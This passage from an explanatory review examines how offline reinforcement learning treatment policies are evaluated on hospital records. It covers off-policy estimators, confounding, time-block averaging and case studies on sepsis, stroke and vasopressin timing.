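The Q-function from training tends to overestimate a policy's value because it is learned by taking maxima, so it can't replace a separate evaluation. In the stroke study, its estimates were 5 to 131 times larger than those from FQE.

Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients, which let them compare FQE's estimates with the returns the policies actually achieved. When the records kept their original, irregular timing, FQE was reasonably accurate. Many medical studies instead average the records into regular blocks of time. With blocks of two or four hours, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, and every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the one that had produced the data. Frost and colleagues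 explain that averaging created patient histories that never happened, which were then used in both training and evaluation.

### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts with a value estimate such as FQE's and uses importance ratios to correct it. It works backwards through each trajectory:

$$\hat{V}^{DR}_t = \hat{V}(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat{V}^{DR}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

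Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio for step $t$, $\hat{V}(s_t)$ is the average of $\hat{Q}(s_t,a)$ over the policy's actions, and the value after the last step is zero. The estimate is the average of $\hat{V}^{DR}_1$ over all trajectories. In the example of the 100 patients, of whom doctors treated 20, suppose the value model predicts a 70 percent recovery rate with the drug when the true rate is 80 percent. The treated patients' recovery rate is 10 points higher than predicted, and each of them counts five times. Averaged over all 100 patients, the correction adds the 10 points that the model missed.

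This estimator is called "doubly robust" because, with good coverage and no confounding, it approaches the right answer if either the ratios or the value estimates are correct. If both are somewhat wrong, it can be worse than either method alone. In long trajectories, the corrections still contain products of ratios, which make the estimate noisy again.

### A favourable test in 2021

In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) compared the methods on a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value. The simulator had 1,440 patient states and eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and ventilation. They trained 96 candidate policies, scored them on 10,000 simulated patients, and repeated this ten times. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a method ranked the candidates in exactly the right order.

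| Method | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation in a learned model of the patients | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| Value estimates or errors from training | below 0.3 |

FQE also took the most computation, because it fits a new series of models for every candidate, while importance sampling needs only one model of the doctors' decisions. Tang and Wiens suggested using weighted importance sampling to narrow the 96 candidates to 24, then FQE to choose among those. This did at least as well as running FQE on all 96, except when only about 500 patients were available.

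These results probably helped make FQE popular, but the test conditions were favorable. The simulated doctors chose treatments at random, so the data covered every action well and no hidden factors influenced the choice. The records had no gaps or measurement errors. Tang and Wiens acknowledge most of these limits, and they also tried data from a nearly optimal doctor, which made selection slightly worse. Ranking candidate policies is also easier than showing that the best one beats current care.

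### When random doses beat the doctors

*Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on real sepsis records, where nobody knows the true values. It compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 patient groups, with three reward designs and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Five of the policies were deliberately naive, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the maximum, so any method that ranks them above experienced doctors is suspect.

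The table gives some of the results for a reward based on an early-warning score for patients' vital signs. Results nearer zero are better. DQN is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network and no added safeguard against unfamiliar actions.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted random doses | −3.78 | −0.30 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
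| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Doctors' recorded return | −4.39 | – |
| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Under weighted importance sampling, choosing doses at random scored higher than the doctors and two well-known cautious methods. Always giving the maximum dose ranked ninth out of ten by that measure but second by the doubly robust measure. DQN scored well on both measures but hardly ever agreed with the doctors. Its agreement score was 0.06, compared with 0.33 for CQL, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

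Much of this is probably noise. CQL's score varied by 1.43 between seeds, more than the gap between the scores for random doses and for the doctors. The results also depended on the reward. When it was based only on survival, the learned policies generally beat the naive ones. A developer who used only one reward and one estimator would not have seen any of this.

Luo and colleagues found that part of the problem came from the model of the doctors' choices. The model made its largest errors where it gave an action a small probability, and dividing by small probabilities produces the largest weights. Calibrating the model so that its probabilities better matched how often doctors took each action made the extreme weights more extreme.

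### Are the patients comparable?

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied a check for covariate balance that is common in medical statistics but rare in reinforcement learning. Covariate balance means that the treated and untreated groups have similar characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, as they do in a randomised trial because treatment is assigned by chance. In hospital records the groups differ, but weighting each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received should make them similar. Suppose doctors treat 400 of 500 frail patients and 100 of 500 sturdy ones. Each treated frail patient gets a weight of 1.25 and each treated sturdy patient a weight of 5, so the weighted treated group counts as 500 frail and 500 sturdy patients.

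For a single decision to treat or not, balance means that the weighted total of each recorded characteristic is about the same in both groups:

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{treated}} \frac{x_i}{\hat{p}_i} \;\approx \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{untreated}} \frac{x_j}{1-\hat{p}_j}$$

Here $x_i$ is a characteristic of patient $i$, such as age, and $\hat{p}_i$ is that patient's estimated probability of treatment. Over several steps, the check compares patients who received different sequences of actions, and each patient's weight is one over the product of the probabilities across those steps. Spear and colleagues interpret a failed check as a sign that the probability model is wrong or that there is hidden confounding. They consider balance necessary but not sufficient for a valid conclusion.

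They used a set-up that Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018 and that much sepsis research has shared since. It covers the period from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after, divided into up to 18 steps. The outcome is death within 90 days. Five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors make 25 possible actions. They used decision trees to model how likely doctors were to choose each action, because the recent studies they followed had no such model.

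By convention, groups count as balanced when their standardised difference is below 0.25, and the sepsis data didn't meet this threshold. Spear and colleagues also set an easier test, which required only that weighting make the groups more alike. In patients kept out of training, weighting met it for only about the first two time steps.

The number of possible sequences grows too fast for weighting to work over more steps. There are 25 after one step, 625 after two and 15,625 after three, so hardly any patients share a sequence. The weights also grow quickly. If every recorded action had a probability of 0.3, a patient's weight would be 11 after two steps and 2.6 billion after 18. Some calculations produced numbers too large for the computer to store. With fluids alone, which leaves five actions, weighting helped for about four steps. Five actions over four steps also make 625 sequences,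 which suggests that there are too few patients to cover many more sequences than that, although the smaller problem's more accurate probability model may also have helped.

Researchers usually control such weights by clipping or by Hajek weighting. Clipping puts a ceiling on the weights. With a ceiling of 1,000 and a probability of 0.3 at each step, every weight reaches the ceiling by the sixth step, and all patients count equally from then on. Equal weights cancel out of the standardised difference, so the comparison is the same as it was before weighting. Hajek weighting, the idea behind weighted importance sampling, divides each weight by the average for patients with the same sequence. Once a sequence has only one patient, that patient's weight is divided by itself and becomes 1, which also removes the adjustment. Both methods made weighting appear to help over the whole stay, although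 it had almost no effect in the later steps.

Spear and colleagues say that the sepsis studies may be biased, because of hidden confounding or a wrong model of the doctors' choices, or that the diagnostic may be too noisy over long sequences to show whether they are. The second explanation has some support, because when they cut the training data to the size of the test data, balance lasted no longer than it did in the test data. The clipped and Hajek results also showed some balance beyond the third step while the weights still varied, which they find encouraging but not rigorous.

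Noise doesn't make the studies reliable, though, and Spear and colleagues conclude that no existing offline study of treatment recommendations is statistically robust. They base this sweeping conclusion on one disease and two random splits of the data. FQE doesn't use these weights, so the imbalance is not direct evidence against it, but hidden confounding would bias FQE as well.

### When the estimators agree

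Many studies report several estimates and treat agreement among them as reassuring. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four to "triangulate" a policy's value: a learned simulator, FQE, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. The last combines FQE's values with importance weights, so it is hardly independent of the two before it. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) applies FQE to a second hospital database. This usefully tests whether a result carries over, but if doctors in both databases respond to the same unrecorded signs, the same bias can appear in both estimates.

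Importance sampling suffers from extreme weights and FQE from a badly fitting value function, so if their estimates agree closely and the effective sample size is decent, neither problem is likely to be large. Zhao therefore treats agreement as a diagnostic that doesn't replace examining the assumptions the estimators share. One such assumption is that the records contain every reward. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, point out that patients who are getting worse may skip the questionnaires that measure their outcome, which can bias both methods.

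A reliable estimate also requires records that preserve the differences between patients that matter for the evaluation. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove that if a single recorded state combines patients who need different evaluation weights, the policy's value can be impossible to determine from any number of records.

The estimators can all agree and still be wrong. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, every record lists only "low blood pressure", but half the patients look sturdy to the doctor and half look frail. Without the drug, 50 percent of the sturdy patients and 10 percent of the frail ones would recover, or 30 percent overall. The doctors withhold it from 400 sturdy patients and 100 frail ones, of whom 210 recover. A developer wants to know how patients would do if nobody got the drug. Importance sampling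 counts each untreated patient twice and gives 42 percent. Weighted importance sampling gives the same figure, as does FQE, which averages the untreated patients' outcomes. The doubly robust estimator also gives 42 percent, because its correction is zero. The effective sample size is 500 and the recorded state is perfectly balanced, since it is the same for everyone, so neither check reveals the error. With a million patients, all four methods would still give about 42 percent.

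## What goes wrong when treatment policies are learned from hospital records?

Many studies of learned treatment policies copy the design of the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, and tested it on a second database from many American hospitals. The system sorted patients' readings into 750 states and, every four hours, chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. The only reward came at the end and depended on whether the patient survived, which in the Boston data meant being alive after 90 days.

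Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value by weighted importance sampling and found it higher than the value of the doctors' own decisions. They also reported that patients died least often when the doses they had received were close to the policy's recommendations. A policy of never treating anyone could produce the same result, because the patients whom doctors leave untreated are mostly the less ill, so this second finding is not direct evidence that the policy is good.

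Critics have objected to most parts of this design. Luo and colleagues call the mortality reward simplistic, and note that later studies added clinical risk scores but disagreed about how heavily to weight them. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study whose effective sample size was 0.21 percent, notes that the AI Clinician's results were not checked with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, recount objections to the four-hour steps. Jeter and colleagues argued in 2019 that such long steps can miss rapid changes in a patient, and Lu and colleagues found in 2021 that one-hour steps produced a significantly different policy.

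Komorowski and colleagues published further details of their method in 2019. The criticism has had little effect on the length of the time steps used in later work. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour steps, and one of those also tried one-hour steps.

### Why a helpful treatment can look deadly

Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who die more often whatever treatment they get. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion confounding by indication. Suppose a drug reduces deaths from 50 to 40 percent among severely ill patients and from 10 to 5 percent among mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 400 of 500 severe cases and 100 of 500 mild ones.

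| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Everyone | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, but the overall death rate is nearly twice as high among patients who got it as among those who didn't. A program trained only on the bottom row would learn to withhold the drug. If it also had data on how ill each patient was, it could compare similarly ill patients and find the benefit.

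Hospital records usually fall between these two cases, because they contain part of what the doctor knew. Suppose the record includes a severity score that correctly classifies 80 percent of severe cases and 80 percent of mild ones. Among patients rated severe, 38 percent die with the drug and 30 percent without it. Among those rated mild, 22.5 percent die with the drug and 12 percent without it. The drug still seems to raise the death rate by about 9 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by 7.5. Adjusting for the score removes only about a quarter of the distortion.

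The stroke study probably contains a real example. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, the rate of recurrent strokes and other vascular events was about one percentage point higher in those given anticoagulants, which are meant to prevent such clots, than in those not given them (p = 0.019). The treated patients' initial strokes were more severe, averaging 6.8 points on a standard scale against 4.2 for the untreated patients, of whom there were only 527. The study got this result even after adjusting for recorded differences between the groups, and attributes it to confounding by indication.

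### A gain that came from the reward

The same study shows how severity can also distort a policy's apparent value through the reward. It used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke admissions at 20 large hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after guidelines changed in April 2018. The policy made two decisions for each patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. Its six options ranged from no clot-preventing drug to combinations of such drugs with a statin, which lowers cholesterol.

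The outcome was the score on the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward was the negative of this score divided by six, with an extra penalty for death and a small bonus for near-complete recovery. A smaller reward after the first decision reflected the change in stroke severity over 24 hours, but it was zero for the about 80 percent of records that lacked that measurement.

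In a preliminary round, the study trained five families of algorithms with the same reward on an earlier selection of patients: CQL, BCQ, IQL, behavioural cloning and the Decision Transformer, a neural network that predicts the next action from the preceding states, actions and returns. None showed evidence of improving on the doctors, and IQL did slightly worse. The study then tried different rewards on the 44,894 patients, using only CQL. It designed 14 rewards in total, six of which mattered for the final analysis.

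With the standard reward, the learned policy showed a small gain over the doctors. Adding a penalty for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours made the gain larger and much more statistically significant (p = 0.0002), and a researcher who stopped there could have reported that the policy beat the doctors.

The study went on to remove baseline severity from the reward. A separate model used 743 facts about each patient, none of them about the treatment under study, to predict the Rankin score, and it explained 70 percent of the variation. The new final reward was

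$$r = -\frac{m - \hat{f}(x_0)}{6}$$

where $m$ is the patient's actual score and $\hat{f}(x_0)$ is the score predicted from the baseline facts $x_0$. A patient with a severe stroke who ends at 4 after a prediction of 4.2 now earns +0.03, where the disability score alone would have given −0.67. A milder case who ends at 1 after a prediction of 0.5 earns −0.08 instead of −0.17. The policy gets credit for patients who did better than expected, whether or not they did well. The study adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way.

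| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 | 0.048 |
| Standard plus deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| Adjusted final outcome, no deterioration penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 | 0.132 |
| Adjusted final outcome, unadjusted penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 | – |
| Both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 | 0.291 |

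Adjusting both parts of the reward reduced the gain from +0.0101 to +0.0025, which is indistinguishable from zero. In 35,744 patients with a one-year outcome, the gain also fell, from +0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 (p = 0.843).

It is a bit strange that the adjustment had any effect. A prediction made from baseline facts is the same whichever drugs the patient then receives, so subtracting it from the actual score should raise the value of the learned policy and of the doctors' decisions equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The fall in that difference suggests that the fitted values did not separate how ill the patients were from what the drugs did, perhaps because the policy's state contained only 421 of the baseline facts. But part of the fall may have occurred because the adjusted reward also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for recovery.

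The fourth row is also hard to interpret as a real effect. Adjusting only the final outcome made the policy look significantly worse than the doctors. In the study, terminal confounding accounts for 218.6 percent of the change, because that adjustment lowered the estimate by 0.0167 and the net fall was only 0.0076. A plainer reading is that the sign of the estimate depended on the reward, and that these records can't show whether the policy is better or worse than the doctors.

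Before the adjustment, hospitals whose doctors disagreed more with the policy seemed to have more to gain from it, a result that might persuade a hospital manager to try the system. This pattern also disappeared after full adjustment, when the correlation between agreement and estimated gain across the 20 hospitals went from −0.495 to −0.026.

### Why the E-value gave false comfort

The study also calculated an E-value, a measure that VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome in order to explain away an observed effect. If $RR$ is the observed risk ratio, then

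$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

A treatment that doubles the chance of recovery has an E-value of $2 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 3.4. A hidden factor could account for the whole effect only if it made both treatment and recovery at least 3.4 times as likely, after adjusting for the recorded factors. A large E-value is therefore usually reassuring.

The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which seems to rule out any plausible confounder missing from the record. But stroke severity was in the record, and it affected the estimate through the reward, a route the E-value doesn't test. The study's term for this problem is reward-embedded confounding.

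The study's method of calculating the E-value also inflated it. The study had a difference between two policies' values, not a risk ratio, so it divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential. The result mostly measures how precise the estimate is. An E-value of 18.37 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 9.4, close to classic estimates for smoking and lung cancer. The gain, if all of it came from the disability score, was 0.06 points on the seven-level Rankin Scale, and the study takes one whole point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The conversion also depends on how many of the 15 evaluation runs count as independent. The study conservatively assumed three. For the same policy and patients, counting five gives an E-value of 35.79, and counting all 15 gives 302.43.

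According to the study itself, the conversion is non-standard and probably overstates the E-value. The study's p-values are likely also too small, because the 15 runs reuse the same patients.

### How far the stroke result reaches

Two further analyses support the conclusion, but they are less independent than the study suggests. The first used separate outcome models for patients with and without statins instead of reinforcement learning. The apparent benefit of statins fell by 75 percent after adjustment, and by 90 percent among the 9,900 patients whose treatment was least predictable. However, this analysis used the same predicted Rankin scores as the reinforcement learning analysis, so an error in them would affect both results. The second analysis does not depend on the adjusted reward. It examined new ischaemic strokes, the kind caused by a blocked artery, in 32,583 patients and found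 no significant reduction for any of three drug comparisons.

The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, because the same baseline facts partly predict treatment. The study estimates this loss at no more than 27 percent. Correcting the third row of the table for this loss would raise the gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still less than 3 percent of a difference that matters to patients.

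A null result is also less surprising here than it might be elsewhere, because these hospitals already followed the guidelines closely and left little for a policy to improve. Disability at three months is a weak measure of the benefit of drugs meant mainly to prevent another stroke. Between the two decisions, 98.3 percent of the recorded features hardly changed, so the program had almost nothing sequential to learn. The analysis excluded about 4,900 patients with no three-month outcome, whose strokes had been more severe on average. In the main group, the reward adjustment was applied only to CQL. The study's sole author, Kihun Rhee, works for JLK, a company that makes medical AI.

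In the registry, a CQL policy trained on patients from before the 2018 guideline change chose the same action as doctors for only 65.4 percent of later patients. This failure can be identified without a causal argument. An ordinary change in medical practice had made the training records out of date, which is a form of distribution shift.

### When the record puts events in the wrong order

Developers who average irregular hospital records into equal blocks of time have to decide which block of readings to pair with each treatment, and both obvious choices can lead to errors.

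Suppose a patient's blood glucose is 7 mmol/L between 4:00 and 8:00 in the morning. At 9:00 it reaches 15, and a nurse raises the insulin at 9:15. The glucose is 9 by 10:30 and 6 by 11:30. The average for the block from 8:00 to noon is 10.

If the developer pairs this average with the insulin increase in the same block, the state includes two readings that the insulin had already lowered. The program then learns from information that nobody had when making the decision. This is called look-ahead bias, and *Off by a Beat* (2026), in npj Digital Medicine, is about the misaligned indexing that causes it. The resulting policy may look good on old records, but at the bedside the later readings don't exist yet. The policy has also learned to raise insulin at an average of 10, although the nurse was responding to 15.

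The usual remedy is to pair each treatment with the readings from the previous block, as Sun and Tang did. In the example, this stops later readings from leaking into the decision but reverses cause and effect. The nurse now appears to have raised the insulin when glucose was 7, a normal value, and the average of 10 appears in the next state, as though the insulin had raised the glucose.

Frost and colleagues measured how often dividing records into blocks of time reverses the apparent order of a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it. They used MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital, and studied 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They identified every case where staff raised the insulin after a high reading or lowered it after a low one. There were 39,342 increases, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 decreases, with a median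 delay of 8 minutes. Dividing the records into blocks reversed the apparent order in more than 70 percent of cases, and wider blocks made the problem worse.

That figure follows almost directly from how fast the staff worked. Two events 14 minutes apart, at a random time of day, fall into the same one-hour block 77 percent of the time and the same four-hour block 94 percent of the time. The faster staff respond to a patient in trouble, the more likely the record is to show the response before the problem. Averaging also hid many dangerously high and low readings and merged separate insulin adjustments into one.

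The recorded dose can misrepresent how much of a drug a patient received. Sun and Tang, following the AI Clinician, recorded the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour block. A patient who needed that dose for ten minutes therefore has the same recorded action as one who needed it for all four hours.

### What fixed intervals do to a policy

To test whether these distortions matter in practice, Frost and colleagues used the diabetes simulator in which FQE had overrated policies trained on averaged records. They made the time between insulin decisions vary at random from 10 minutes to two hours, and used a moderately good policy to generate ten million time steps of records. They then trained policies with behavioural cloning, IQL and CQL on three versions of these records: the original, one averaged into blocks, and one that divided every decision into ten-minute pieces. They repeated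 each combination of method and version 50 times and tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients kept out of training.

When trained on records with the original timing, IQL and CQL did substantially better than the policy that had generated the records. Grouping the records into two-hour blocks removed that advantage, and four-hour blocks made the results up to 60 percent worse than with the original timing. The AI Clinician made four-hour blocks standard in sepsis research. In Frost and colleagues' review of 50 healthcare studies, 43 had resampled their data, and only one explicitly modelled the irregular timing of decisions.

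Dividing the records into ten-minute pieces avoids the averaging, and FQE stayed fairly accurate on these data. But the division turns an insulin dose held for an hour into six separate decisions. A policy trained on such records is trained as if it could correct a dose ten minutes later, when in use it may have to wait two hours while the dose keeps running. Only IQL beat the original policy when trained on these data, and only modestly. The ten-minute policies performed disappointingly even when they were allowed to decide every ten minutes, which Frost and colleagues attribute to small errors building up over many more decisions.

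Their alternative is to keep each decision's real duration. If $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision, $R$ the discounted reward collected in between, and $V(s')$ the value of the next state, the target for learning becomes

$$R + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten minutes, the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.99 if that state comes ten minutes later and by about 0.89 if it comes two hours later. With this small change to the Bellman equation, the developer doesn't have to invent a regular timetable.

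The simulator probably exaggerates the damage in some ways. It has only a few measurements per patient, so averaging loses a larger share of the information than it would in a full hospital record. Its decisions also come at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The reversals in the MIMIC-IV records don't depend on the simulator, but they can't show how much worse a real policy would be.

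Sun and Tang's findings on real sepsis records are less clear. They trained BCQ policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. One- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results when training used a fixed model of the doctors' choices, but the pattern changed when BCQ learned that model during training. They judged the policies by weighted importance sampling, which gets noisier with every extra step. An 80-hour stay has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps, so the shorter steps that preserve events also make this evaluation less reliable.

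### Copying a decision to stop treatment

A record can list the right times and doses but leave out why the doctor chose them. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors may withdraw vasopressors because the aim is no longer to keep the patient alive. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) points out that the sepsis data have no label for this change of aim, so the records show only a very ill patient whose treatment was reduced. Ren and Liao call it "toxic mimicry" when a policy copies this pattern for patients whom doctors are still trying to save.

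Ren and Liao tested for it by changing patients' readings and checking how the recommended doses changed. Their main test varied lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Under septic shock guidelines, high lactate is a reason to continue resuscitation, so the recommended treatment should not fall as lactate rises. They set every patient's lactate to each of 15 levels in turn, across six four-hour steps, and left everything else as recorded.

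One study compared two policies trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT, a version of the Decision Transformer, learned to imitate the doctors' doses and received the earlier doses in each patient's record as input. HCT-RL did not receive earlier doses, and its training combined imitation with a value function and CQL's penalty.

| Measure | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in matching doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
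| Value estimated by FQE | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Change in treatment as lactate rises | falls about 15%, then partly recovers | rises about 10% |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |

MedDT scored better on both standard measures but moved in the wrong direction on the lactate test. In another test, Ren and Liao lowered blood pressure alone, then lowered it while raising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased vasopressors more steeply in the second case, as a doctor would. MedDT responded about equally in both cases, and on patients from MIMIC-IV it gave lower doses when heart rate and lactate were also worse.

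These tests reveal troubling behaviour in one policy, but its cause is less certain. Ren and Liao infer that MedDT learned it from comfort-care patients, but they did not test this by identifying such patients, for instance from doctors' notes, and retraining without them. MedDT's response could also be extrapolation error, because raising lactate alone creates patients unlike anyone in the data, with extreme lactate but unchanged blood pressure and past doses. The lactate test combined fluids and vasopressors in one number, so it doesn't support the paper's more specific statement that MedDT reduced vasopressors. And because the two policies differ in several ways, the tests can't show that hiding past doses made HCT-RL safer.

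The lactate result also comes from only the best of five training runs for each policy, and Ren and Liao did not repeat it on MIMIC-IV. A repeat there would not have tested it at another hospital, because both databases come from the same one. Testing elsewhere matters because the practice MedDT may have copied varies widely. A review that Ren and Liao cite found that the share of intensive-care deaths preceded by withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0 to 84 percent.

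Copying is mainly a danger for policies trained to imitate doctors. A policy rewarded for survival may make the opposite error. Because most patients taken off life support die, low doses would look deadlier than they are, and the policy could learn to continue aggressive treatment when it no longer helps. Removing comfort-care patients from the data would reduce both errors, but only if the hospital recorded who they were.

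## Has a learned treatment policy been shown to help patients?

The further developers have tested a policy beyond old records, the more convincing the evidence that it helps patients. Zhao sorts this evidence into the six rungs of what he calls the evidence ladder.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Reasons for the chosen states, actions and rewards |
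| 2. Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks of coverage, confounding and missing data |
| 3. Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty |
| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, sensitivity analyses, shifted conditions |
| 5. Prospective study | Does the policy help in real care? | Silent trials, micro-randomised trials, controlled rollout |
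| 6. Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, response to drift, repeated audits |

A silent trial runs the policy on current patients without showing its advice to staff. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones but don't replace them, so a well-run trial can't make up for a reward that means little to patients. The ladder also classifies evidence by kind rather than strength, so a study of 16 patients with no comparison group can be on the fifth rung.

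### A rule for starting vasopressin

The strongest retrospective evidence concerns when to add a second drug in septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors start with norepinephrine, and guidelines suggest considering vasopressin as well if the pressure stays too low. No randomised trial has settled the timing. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide when to add vasopressin.

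The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, it recommended either starting vasopressin or waiting. They held out another 628 patients from the same hospitals for internal validation, then tested the rule on 10,217 patients in three external datasets covering 227 hospitals.

The rule would have given vasopressin to 87 percent of patients in the external data, while doctors gave it to 31 percent. It would have started the drug a median of four hours after shock began instead of five, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Its return, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52).

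A separate regression compared deaths in hospital when care matched the rule, hour by hour, and when it didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of dying were 19 percent lower when doctors did what the rule would have done (adjusted odds ratio 0.81).

### How well the result holds up

Kalimouttou and colleagues ran an unusually thorough set of checks, which makes the weak points easy to find.

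| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, three external datasets | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Pittsburgh dataset, adding hospital and ward features | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Two-hour steps | not significant | – |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | not significant | – |
| Falsification: death in an odd or even hour | 1.17 | 0.94 to 1.44 |
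| Falsification: vasopressin for everyone at two hours | 1.10 | 0.94 to 1.30 |

The E-value, the strength a hidden factor would need to fully account for the result, is only 1.46. Because death was common in these patients, the usual method approximates the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, which is 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, and $1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11}$ is about 1.46. The same calculation for the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a weaker hidden factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

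Factors of that strength are easy to imagine. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, adds antibiotics and bacterial culture results to these missing factors. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could save lives whichever drug the patient gets.

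Their defence rests partly on the two falsification tests, which look for effects where none should exist. Neither found a significant one, but the first would not detect hidden differences in severity, because how ill a patient is has no obvious bearing on whether death comes in an odd or an even hour. The second is more informative. If early vasopressin were merely a marker of attentive care, giving it to everyone at two hours should have looked beneficial too, and it didn't. But that result makes the learned rule's benefit puzzling. The rule also treats nearly everyone, only about two hours later, so almost all of its benefit would have to come from choosing the right hour for each patient.

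There is little direct evidence about giving vasopressin in the hour the rule recommends. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended the drug and doctors gave it at some point, only 338 (14 percent) received it in that hour.

In the internal validation, the rule's estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. With only 628 patients, this estimate is too imprecise to support or contradict the external result. The external datasets make it unlikely that the rule only fits peculiarities of the California hospitals, but they can't remove a bias that doctors everywhere share.

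### The reward and the independent critics

The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), an online review of the study, lists the points that made up the reward. Death subtracted 20 points and each hour of survival added 1. Improvements over the next few hours also added points, with 3 for a fall in an organ failure score and 1 each for better lactate, blood pressure or norepinephrine dose. If we ignore discounting and these smaller bonuses, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores the same 24 points as one who dies there after 44 hours.

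The review also objects that the bonuses count some improvements twice, since the Q-function already includes future rewards. The training method, fitted Q-iteration, did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, which leaves it vulnerable to extrapolation error.

The loss of significance under equal weights may be less serious than it looks. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death count for even less, so a worse policy is not very surprising. They would prefer a version in which the smaller rewards can never outweigh a death. They also consider the simple rules that OVISS beat too weak for a fair comparison. One of them waited for a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, but some doctors already add vasopressin between 0.25 and 0.5.

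Murray and colleagues call the benefit larger than expected, because randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Their caution is fair, but the trials don't contradict OVISS. Its implied risk ratio of 0.90 falls within that interval, and better timing might reduce deaths more than the drugs did on average in those trials.

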